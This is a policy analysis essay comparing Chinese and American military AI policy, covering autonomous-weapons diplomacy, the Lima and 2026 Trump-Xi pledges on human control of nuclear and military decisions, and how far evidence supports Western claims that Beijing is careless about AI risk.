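China's reported support looks less generous when compared with its votes in New York. China did not vote for a mild resolution in the General Assembly, where no country could block it, but was reportedly willing to accept a stronger proposal in Geneva, where Russia could block it. This behavior is consistent with wanting credit for supporting a treaty without wanting the treaty itself, but also with a sincere belief that autonomous weapons should be dealt with only in the CCW, as China has argued for years.

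Campaigners now talk of leaving the CCW, and Løvold thinks countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. If they take it to the General Assembly, a majority could open negotiations over Russia's objections. China would then have to decide whether to help write a treaty that Russia could no longer block.

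## Leaders' statements on human control of nuclear weapons and major military action

As chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping commands China's nuclear forces, so his statements about them should count for more than an ambassador's vote in Geneva. He accepted his clearest limit on AI in war on 16 November 2024, when he met President Biden in Lima, Peru. Both governments reported that the two leaders wanted people to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

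### Two accounts of the Lima meeting

The two governments' accounts match on nuclear weapons but differ on other aspects of AI. The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) with the Chinese foreign ministry's English text, published in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
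| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use them | Both leaders "stressed the need to maintain human control" over that decision |
| International cooperation on AI | Included | Included |
| Addressing AI risks and improving AI safety | Included | Absent |
| Developing military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner" | Included | Absent |

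The Chinese-language account by 韩 and 杨 of the state news agency Xinhua has the same gaps, so translation doesn't explain them. A shorter English report from Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), adds that humans should have this control "instead of AI", which neither government's formal account states explicitly.

Each government chooses what to put in such an account, so the gaps don't prove that Xi disagreed with the missing sentences. Chinese diplomats have since asked the UN for caution with military AI in similar terms. Still, Beijing left out the promise about developing other military AI, which would have applied to weapons that the PLA is working on now. It published the promise about nuclear launch, a decision that, as far as anyone knows, no Chinese leader wanted to hand to a machine.

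### Why Beijing took so long to agree

Washington had spent months urging China to drop its long-standing resistance to nuclear arms talks, according to *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon*. The two countries briefly resumed talks in November 2023, but these stalled, and a senior American official publicly complained about China's lack of response. In July 2024 China suspended further talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Its reluctance was therefore at least partly about its wider relationship with the United States, so it is poor evidence that Beijing wanted to keep the option of automated launch.

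After the Lima meeting, a reporter asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether China had changed its position since September, when it refused to endorse the Seoul summit's text, which included a passage on nuclear weapons. Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing and said only that the two governments did not have this agreement at their previous summit, a year earlier in Woodside, California (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

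Sullivan was fairly modest about what the agreement achieved. He did not believe anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He thought the longer-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. He saw a simple principle as a good place to start, but had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

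The principle required little change in US policy. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the Biden administration had already included an explicit prohibition in a national security memorandum the month before. No comparable Chinese order is publicly known.

### What the nuclear sentence leaves out

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before a leader makes that decision, satellites and radars have to detect a possible attack, a person or a machine has to judge whether it is real, and staff have to prepare options. AI could do much of this work without breaching the statement.

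Suppose an AI system checks satellite data for missile launches once a minute, and mistakes something harmless for an attack once in every million checks. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the system would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false, even though the system is right 99.9999 percent of the time when nothing is happening. A leader who understood this would wait for other evidence, but one who had only a few minutes and had heard mostly about the system's accuracy might order a launch, which would still be a human decision, as the statement requires.

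The statement also sets no minimum time for the decision and doesn't specify which human must make it or what information that person should have. It includes no verification measures either. Satellites can't reveal the software in a command post the way they can reveal missile silos, so inspectors would need access to some of the most secret systems either country owns. Neither government has offered that access.

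### AI in Chinese nuclear warning and command

There is little public evidence about AI in China's nuclear forces, and most of it concerns what China might want from AI. The PLA's published purchase requests omit classified work, which almost certainly includes software for nuclear command. But they do include systems for predicting political tensions, which could influence a nuclear decision without being connected to any missile.

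Early warning is probably where AI would be most useful. The Pentagon's recent annual reports describe China as working towards "early warning counterstrike", which would allow it to launch missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This requires a fast and reliable judgment about what the sensors have detected. AI could help combine data from several sensors and rule out false alarms, or it could make errors that nobody has time to catch. Pursuing this capability would give China a motive to use AI for early warning, but the Pentagon's description doesn't establish that it has.

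Most of the available evidence, including the Party's insistence on political control, points towards humans keeping command. PLA Daily also published an argument by Yuan Yun and colleagues for keeping humans in charge of weapons, five years before Xi endorsed the idea in Lima. But Rong and Hu's article on AGI, published two months after Lima, left open who would have the authority to fire.

Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing that countries broadly agree that nuclear command and control should stay strictly outside the reach of AI (Yang 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). That seems too optimistic, given that no permanent member of the Security Council voted for the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on the subject.

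Geiss wanted Washington and Beijing to consider a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the same event that the two countries should lead in making rules because they dominate AI. In Yang's account, Zhou didn't propose a specific limit on nuclear systems.

### The September 2026 summit in Washington

Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026). They made further progress on this during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

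Xi sounded more worried about AI than Trump, his host. He said publicly that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign of his continuing opposition to guardrails. According to the newspaper, the visit was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

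Xi had other reasons to call for cooperation. In the same talks he asked the two countries to use their respective strengths in AI instead of "guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). China has long objected to American controls on chip exports, and it could ask for chips more easily as a partner in AI safety than as a rival. Xi's concern may be sincere, but he had something to gain by expressing it either way.

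The summit had three results that bear on AI or military crises, all in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026):

- a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November 2026
- a communication channel for AI incidents
- an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible"

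CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who said the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The military memorandum was only a promise to finish a document. The AI channel may be more novel, but the two governments' announcements do not define an "AI incident". The term could cover a cyberattack by an AI agent that its developer cannot stop, or a military drone that strays across a border. If it covers the cyberattack, the channel is the only concrete measure from these summits that addresses loss of control of general AI. The channel would still depend on officials answering calls, which Chinese officials declined to do during the balloon dispute in 2023.

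The American announcement calls the same arrangement the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title is not evidence that the two governments plan to discuss machines far more capable than people. CBS News reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, and Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it respected the change and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

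### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

The two governments' accounts differed more after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an important agreement on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several significantly different ways.

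He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would rule out missile defences that fire without waiting for a person, which PLA writers recommend and other armed forces also want. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

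That last version would restrict very little. It would allow a general to order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose its own targets, because a human was involved in launching the operation. Someone also has to decide what counts as major. A nuclear strike does, so Bessent's wording would cover the Lima pledge, but a single drone attack on a ship might not, even if it could start a war.

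The Chinese account doesn't confirm any of these versions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this remark to Xi alone and reports no reply from Trump. It doesn't mention the AI dialogue due that month, the incident channel, the military memorandum or any agreement about military operations.

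Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. Taken literally, "always" under human control would include military AI, and Fu Cong had said much the same about military AI at the UN in September. Beijing also left military AI out of its account of the Lima meeting, although the White House reported a joint position on it. China may be willing to state such principles at the UN but not to share a commitment on military AI with Washington, though two short accounts are weak evidence of this.

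Bessent is also an odd person to announce a limit on military operations, since he runs neither the armed forces nor the State Department. He raised it in an interview that also covered chip sales and the need to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. For now, Bessent's statement is better evidence of what the Trump administration wanted to announce than of what China accepted.

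### How much the nuclear pledge cost China

The Lima statement is stronger evidence than the Shenzhen one because both governments published it and Xi made it himself. But no public change in Chinese practice followed, and China has not published a rule for its nuclear forces, described its safeguards or invited anyone to examine them. This lack of visible action does not show bad faith, because if China never intended to automate launch, it may have had nothing to change.

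A government that secretly planned to automate launch could also have made the statement, because nobody could have checked it. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking there is a 10 percent chance that China has such a plan. If a government without a plan would make the statement 90 percent of the time, and a government with one would make it 60 percent of the time, the statement should lower the analyst's estimate to about 7 percent.

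These figures are illustrative and depend on why a government would want automation. A government that wanted to deter an attack by making retaliation certain would have to let its enemies know about the plan, so it would be much less likely to make a pledge denying it. However, the Soviet Union kept quiet about Perimeter, its semi-automatic system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, so a government might still keep such a plan secret.

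China's nuclear policy made the pledge easier still. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that plans to absorb an attack and retaliate later has less need for a machine's speed. If its leaders and enough of its missiles survive, the leaders can take hours to decide how to respond. So China gave up little in Lima, but so did the United States, which has no policy against first use and had already adopted its own prohibition.

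A no-first-use policy still leaves China some reasons to automate nuclear launch decisions. Leaders who expect the other side to strike first may worry that the attack will kill them before they can give an order, the same fear that led to Perimeter. Launching a counterstrike on early warning, which China could still describe as retaliation, would also cut the decision time from hours to minutes. If China completes that capability, keeping a person in control of the launch decision will be harder than it was when Xi made the promise.

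## How far the military evidence supports Western judgments of Chinese risk attitudes

Specialists in Chinese military AI have mostly avoided saying what Beijing thinks about catastrophic AI risk. The boldest judgments come from people who rely on non-military evidence or cite no evidence.

Drexel and Kelley published *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) in Foreign Affairs. Three years later President Trump put a similar judgment into official policy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, he wrote that America's competitors were using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He presumably had China in mind, but he named no country, and the public text contains no evidence for the claim.

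| Who and when | Evidence | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kania, April 2018 | A proposed ban on use only, announced on the same day as details of an air force swarm contest | The proposal is unlikely to stop Beijing from building autonomous weapons |
| Drexel and Kelley, May 2023 | Public optimism, silenced whistleblowers, past cover-ups | AI accidents are a greater danger in China than anywhere else |
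| Stokes, February 2024 | PLA plans and an ambiguous policy on autonomous weapons | China could field such weapons if the technology matures |
| Mayer, 2025 | A PLA textbook and one journal article on AGI | China is more willing to test high-risk applications |
| Georgetown researchers, *China's AI Arsenal* in Foreign Affairs, March 2026 | Thousands of PLA purchase requests | The PLA wants to use AI to gain an advantage over the United States |
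| Trump, June 2026 | None given | Competitors care little about human oversight |

Kania, Stokes and the Georgetown researchers judged what China wants or might build. The military evidence supports those judgments fairly well, and they would hold whether or not Chinese leaders fear a catastrophe. Stokes explicitly left the question of attitudes open. He thought the Party's obsession with control might lead it either to distrust opaque AI or to trust programmable machines more than people, and he couldn't yet tell which impulse would prevail.

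Mayer draws a conclusion about risk, but bases it mostly on a single Chinese author's view of AGI. Drexel and Kelley therefore make the most developed case that Beijing is careless, and they use almost no military evidence to make it.

### The argument from safety culture

Drexel and Kelley open their article with Chernobyl. The superpowers spent the Cold War building nuclear weapons, but the period's worst nuclear catastrophe happened in 1986 at an obscure power station, where operators made a series of mistakes with a flawed reactor and an authoritarian government bungled the response. The arms race had drawn attention away from this less obvious danger. If AI follows the same pattern, the most likely source of disaster is something other than PLA swarms.

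In Joe Webster's interview, Kelley said that about four in five Chinese people are more optimistic about AI than worried, compared with about 35 percent of Americans. She didn't think that optimism was dangerous by itself, but she was troubled by its sources, including a loose safety culture and a state that makes people forget disasters to avoid a backlash. Drexel added examples such as He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos, and the mishandling of COVID.

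The example of He Jiankui is less damning than it sounds, because a Chinese court jailed him in 2019. The point about forgetting is harder to answer, because engineers learn from accidents that other people report, and a country that hides its accidents will probably have more of them. But that would be true even if its leaders were deeply afraid of AI. Drexel and Kelley make a decent case that accidents are more likely in China, but a weaker one that Beijing has knowingly traded safety for speed.

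Kelley and Drexel also gave little weight to contrary evidence. Kelley asked whether China's support for international standards was "all for show", and Drexel thought the Chinese writers who discussed AI safety before ChatGPT seemed somewhat peripheral. Drexel's impression was reasonable in mid-2023 but is now out of date. By 2025 the Carnegie Endowment was describing how the China AI Safety and Development Association gives a formal platform to Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an important outside adviser to China's cabinet. Their access doesn't guarantee that their views will prevail.

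Sheehan and Singer took such civilian evidence seriously and still judged that China gives development more weight than risk. Theirs is probably the best-supported version of the critical view, and almost none of its support comes from evidence about the PLA. The Georgetown researchers, who know the PLA's purchases in detail, did not try to infer how the leadership regards catastrophe.

### The same argument applied to Washington

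The argument that China puts advantage ahead of safety combines three premises: its military sees AI as a route to superiority, its government draws on civilian AI, and its diplomats keep their options open. If these premises support that conclusion about China, they should support it about any government that meets them. American officials have supplied evidence that the United States meets all three, often in blunter language than Chinese officials use.

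When Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth launched an AI strategy in January 2026, he said the US must ensure "America's military AI dominance", according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*. In June Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that will combine the military's scattered drone efforts. The project's leaders want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating the command requires legislation, but the leaders noted that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't provide it. If the PLA had announced a command like this on a one-year schedule, Western analysts would very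 likely have cited it as a sign of haste.

The American state also draws heavily on civilian AI. Trump's memorandum orders agencies to make the most advanced commercial models available to national security staff "without delay". It also requires them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. This is meant to stop suppliers from vetoing missions, but it might also prevent a laboratory that found a dangerous fault in its own model from withdrawing it without the government's consent. Analysts have a similar worry about Chinese laboratories under military-civil fusion.

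In Geneva the United States has been more openly opposed to a treaty than China has. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), it submitted a working paper on 4 November 2026 that proposed five more years of expert talks towards a non-binding text. American officials argued that states can update non-binding rules more quickly, and that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. They added that autonomy can make attacks safer for civilians, so states should not hamper "responsible innovation". Similarly, Chinese diplomats said in 2018 that they didn't want the talks to impede the development of AI.

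None of this shows directly how Washington ranks speed against safety, but a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* comes close. In it, Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend, but Hegseth may have meant something looser, such as agreement among parts of the bureaucracy. He was clearer about testing. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he says "we are blowing up these barriers" and lists test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks".

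No senior Chinese commander is publicly known to have made such an explicit choice. Kong Rui and colleagues came closest when they compared giving up military AI agents to giving up food for fear of choking, but they did so in a newspaper column and also called for safety valves and red lines. If Defence Minister Dong Jun had written Hegseth's sentence, many analysts would probably treat it as their best evidence of Beijing's attitude to risk.

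It would still be imperfect evidence. A minister who wants to hurry a slow bureaucracy will exaggerate, and his subordinates know it. Trump's memorandum also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and tells agencies to prioritize research on those qualities. Someone who reads Hegseth generously for these reasons should be equally generous with a Chinese general who calls for faster intelligentization.

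The comparison undermines the claim that Beijing is unusually careless, since the same kinds of evidence exist for its main rival. It doesn't show that Beijing is careful, because the evidence may mean that both governments are careless.

Russian diplomats voted against every UN resolution on autonomous weapons or military AI from 2023 to 2025, while China abstained or raised no objection. Judged by arms diplomacy alone, Russia would look the most reckless of the three powers and China the least. An analyst who rejects that ranking must be relying on other evidence, such as China's political system or its record with other technologies, and should argue from it directly.

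### Whether published rules and open criticism change the answer

The best argument for treating the cases differently is that Americans can read and publicly criticise their military's rules on autonomous weapons. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

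Under the directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and approval at the same level again before fielding. If engineers later change the algorithm, the targets or the intended environment so much that the weapon goes beyond what the officials approved, it needs a new review. Developers must test it in realistic conditions against an adversary who takes countermeasures. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended has to stop or ask its operator for more input. A swarm that had lost its radio link therefore could not keep searching for targets beyond those limits.

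The directive also has large gaps. A weapon doesn't need the senior review if people supervise it and it defends bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming equipment, as a missile-defence system does. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber weapons. Yuan Yun and colleagues proposed much the same division in PLA Daily.

The directive also does not explain which levels of judgment are appropriate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a more basic disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

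The rules are also changing. Trump's memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version since. Until it does, nobody outside the government can say whether the senior reviews will remain.

Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance, which the Biden administration had used to prohibit AI from making the nuclear launch decision. The public text of the new memorandum does not replace this ban, although the classified annex it calls for, or some other order, may. Trump probably wanted to clear away his predecessor's policies and had no plan to automate a launch. But if Beijing had published such a ban and then withdrawn it, few Western analysts would have accepted that explanation.

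Americans did object. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He worried most that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into killing people in a host country, which could then close its bases to American forces. He argued mostly from the need to preserve American power, much as PLA authors often justify safety by its military usefulness.

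Campaigners were harsher. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of "lip service" to civil liberties. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticized the January strategy for measuring success by speed of adoption rather than reliability.

Congress can audit the Pentagon's use of AI and legislate limits on it. In October 2026, its auditors reported that officials acknowledged Pentagon weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes stricter rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee had already drafted in June. The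 draft would write the existing reviews into law, require a way to stop each weapon, create a database of failures and near misses, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the administration's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that has to judge the tests. Price (2026) reports in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that in late October Congress was still only considering safeguards while Hegseth pushed for faster adoption.

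No Chinese legislator is known to have publicly demanded that the defence minister explain a weapons policy, and no independent auditor publishes reports on whether the PLA follows its own rules. If an American programme goes badly wrong, someone has a better chance of finding out and forcing a change than if a Chinese one does. This makes accidents less likely, which supports the part of Drexel and Kelley's argument about whistleblowers and hidden disasters.

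The military evidence supports a judgment about attitudes much less. An auditor can restrain officials who don't care about safety without making them care. The Pentagon's 2023 directive is somewhat better evidence of concern, because it forces programme managers to accept delays that an indifferent government would be less likely to impose. That argument is weaker now that the US president and defence secretary are trying to speed things up. China may have similar unpublished rules.

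Differences in openness also distort the comparison. Hegseth's memo and the auditors' report are available partly because the United States is relatively open, so an analyst who counts damaging documents will tend to find more against Washington. Treating secrecy as a sign of guilt would bias the comparison against Beijing instead.

### A worked update

Probabilities can show more precisely how little a military build-up reveals about Beijing's view of AI risk. Suppose an analyst thinks China's leaders are equally likely to be indifferent to an AI catastrophe or worried about one. Suppose also that an indifferent government would be 95 percent likely to build up its military AI, and a worried one 85 percent likely, because it still has rivals. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

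In a hypothetical set of 1,000 Chinas, 500 have governments that are indifferent to catastrophic AI risk and 500 have governments that are worried about it. Of the indifferent governments, 475 build up, and so do 425 of the worried ones. An analyst who learns that the real China is building up can narrow the possibilities to those 900. The government is indifferent in 475 of them, so the evidence raises the probability of indifference from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

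Now suppose the analyst learns that a government has done something that 30 percent of indifferent governments would do but only 3 percent of worried ones would, such as fielding a weapon after its own testers had shown that nobody could reliably stop it. Out of 500 indifferent governments and 500 worried ones, 150 indifferent and 15 worried governments would do this, so the probability of indifference rises to about 91 percent. The evidence is strong, even though most indifferent governments would not do this, because a worried government is only a tenth as likely to do it.

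There is no public evidence that China has done anything of the kind. If such conduct always became public, the lack of evidence would lower the probability that Beijing is indifferent from 50 to about 42 percent. If only one case in five became public, the probability would fall only to 49 percent. Because China is so secretive, the lack of public evidence is only slightly reassuring.

An analyst's starting view affects the conclusion much more than the military build-up does. Someone who began 80 percent sure that Beijing was indifferent, perhaps because of COVID, would end at about 82 percent. Someone who began at 20 percent, perhaps after reading statements by Chinese scientists, would end at about 22 percent. Even after years of studying the same parade and contracts, the two could still disagree almost as much as they did at the start.

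### Why twenty signs can amount to one

An analyst might reply that there is much more evidence, including Xi's speeches, the revised textbook, hundreds of newspaper articles, thousands of contracts, the swarm tests and the parade. If each of twenty such signs were 95 percent likely from an indifferent government and 85 percent likely from a worried one, multiplying their likelihood ratios would raise the probability of indifference from 50 to about 90 percent. Twenty barely informative signs would then have almost the same effect as the weapon that ignored its testers.

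This calculation is wrong because the signs are not independent. Xi told the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentization, which gave textbook writers reason to revise, editors reason to print articles on the subject, and units reason to buy AI. An analyst who already knows about Xi's decision should expect all of these things from either kind of government. If his decision caused all twenty signs, together they are evidence only that he made it, and the probability stays at about 53 percent.

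Most cases fall between these extremes, because an item can carry some information of its own. Readers can judge how much by asking whether it would surprise someone who already knew that China had decided to build up its military. Another purchase of translation software would not surprise that person, but an order that lets a swarm attack in a city after losing contact might, because a government could pursue intelligentization without giving that order.

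The 85 percent figure is the easiest part of this example to dispute. If fear stopped half of worried governments from building up, the same evidence would raise a 50 percent prior that Beijing is unworried to about 66 percent. But the conduct of other countries suggests that more than half of worried governments would build up. The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit and co-sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI, and its defence minister still says it is urgent to develop the technology. If a government that has done so much to promote restraint also wants military AI, a build-up is weak evidence that China's government doesn't care about the risk.

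### Fearing advanced AI while racing in military AI

The worked example treats worry about AI as a single thing, but a government could be worried about losing control of general AI and relaxed about drones. A drone swarm that recognises vehicles and divides up targets can kill the wrong people, but it can't design its own successor or deceive its developers about its aims. Giving up such swarms would do little to prevent a laboratory from building a system that could do either.

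China's leaders also have a motive for such a combination. Stokes points to the dictum that "the party controls the gun", which Mao coined and Xi has reaffirmed. A Party with that priority might welcome weapons it can control and still dread a general AI that nobody can. Xi has publicly pressed the PLA to adopt AI faster and has also called for measures to prevent a loss of control. That record fits this pattern, but it would also fit a leader who talks about control mainly for diplomatic effect.

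China may be less committed than the United States to building the most dangerous systems. Metacast's *China's Not the Problem. We Are* summarises a 2026 podcast with Kyle Chan of Brookings, who doubts that the two countries are in the same race. In this summary, the United States prioritises AGI and superintelligence, while China concentrates on practical applications and wide deployment. A country with China's priorities could use AI throughout its military and still add less than its rival to the risk from general AI. But China's preference for practical uses might come from a shortage of advanced chips or a judgment about what is profitable, and have little to do with fear of catastrophe.

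Rivalry can also make a government that fears an AI catastrophe move faster. Suppose a government thinks its rival is already racing, and it assigns a loss of 100 to a catastrophe and 20 to the rival gaining a decisive lead. If it holds back, it expects a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 50 percent chance that the rival gets the lead, for an expected loss of 5 plus 10, or 15. If it races too, the chance of catastrophe rises to 8 percent, but the chance that the rival gets the lead falls to 20 percent. The expected loss is then 8 plus 4, or 12, so the government races.

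The government in this example fears catastrophe far more than defeat, but restraint on its own part would lower the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points, because its rival would keep racing. With these made-up numbers, it would hold back on its own only if racing pushed the chance of catastrophe above 11 percent. It would much prefer that both sides slowed down. If that cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 percent and gave neither side a lead, its expected loss would be 1.

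Chinese fear of AI may already be contributing to a nuclear build-up that Washington finds threatening. Stokes reports that Chinese experts worry that American AI could track China's mobile missiles and perhaps its submarines, which would make its nuclear forces easier to destroy in a first strike. He thinks this worry may be one of several reasons why China is expanding its arsenal.

Each side also uses the other to justify its own haste. PLA writers cite American plans as a reason for China to hurry. In his memorandum, Trump complains about competitors' lack of oversight and then orders American agencies to go faster. A poorly supported judgment about Chinese attitudes can therefore do harm. If Americans speed up because they believe China is reckless, Chinese planners will notice and may respond, which will seem to confirm the belief.

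The argument that a government can fear a technology and still rush to build it is strongest when being second is dangerous, and it is not obvious that a country loses much by fielding an autonomous swarm a year after its rival. The argument is also a convenient excuse, since any government can say it would slow down if others did. A government whose fear never changes what it builds will have about as many accidents as an indifferent government with the same programmes.

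Military AI and general AI are also becoming harder to separate. Trump's memorandum orders agencies to bring the newest frontier models into national security work, and PLA units have asked for systems based on DeepSeek and Qwen. A military that depends on general-purpose models has reason to want better ones quickly and to resist limits on the laboratories that make them. The claim that a state can race in military AI while being careful with general AI is therefore more plausible for the drones of 2020 than for the command software that the American and Chinese militaries now want.

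Whether Beijing fears catastrophic AI risk or is indifferent to it matters for policy, even if its arsenal looks the same either way. An indifferent government would gain only its rival's delay from a mutual slowdown, so it would probably cheat if it could. A frightened government would also benefit from its own restraint, provided it could be sure the other side was complying. Drexel told Webster that nobody should expect China to follow international AI norms without solid verification, and he recommended monitoring Chinese laboratories and limiting their access to chips. An agreement with a government that is racing because it is afraid would need verification just as much.
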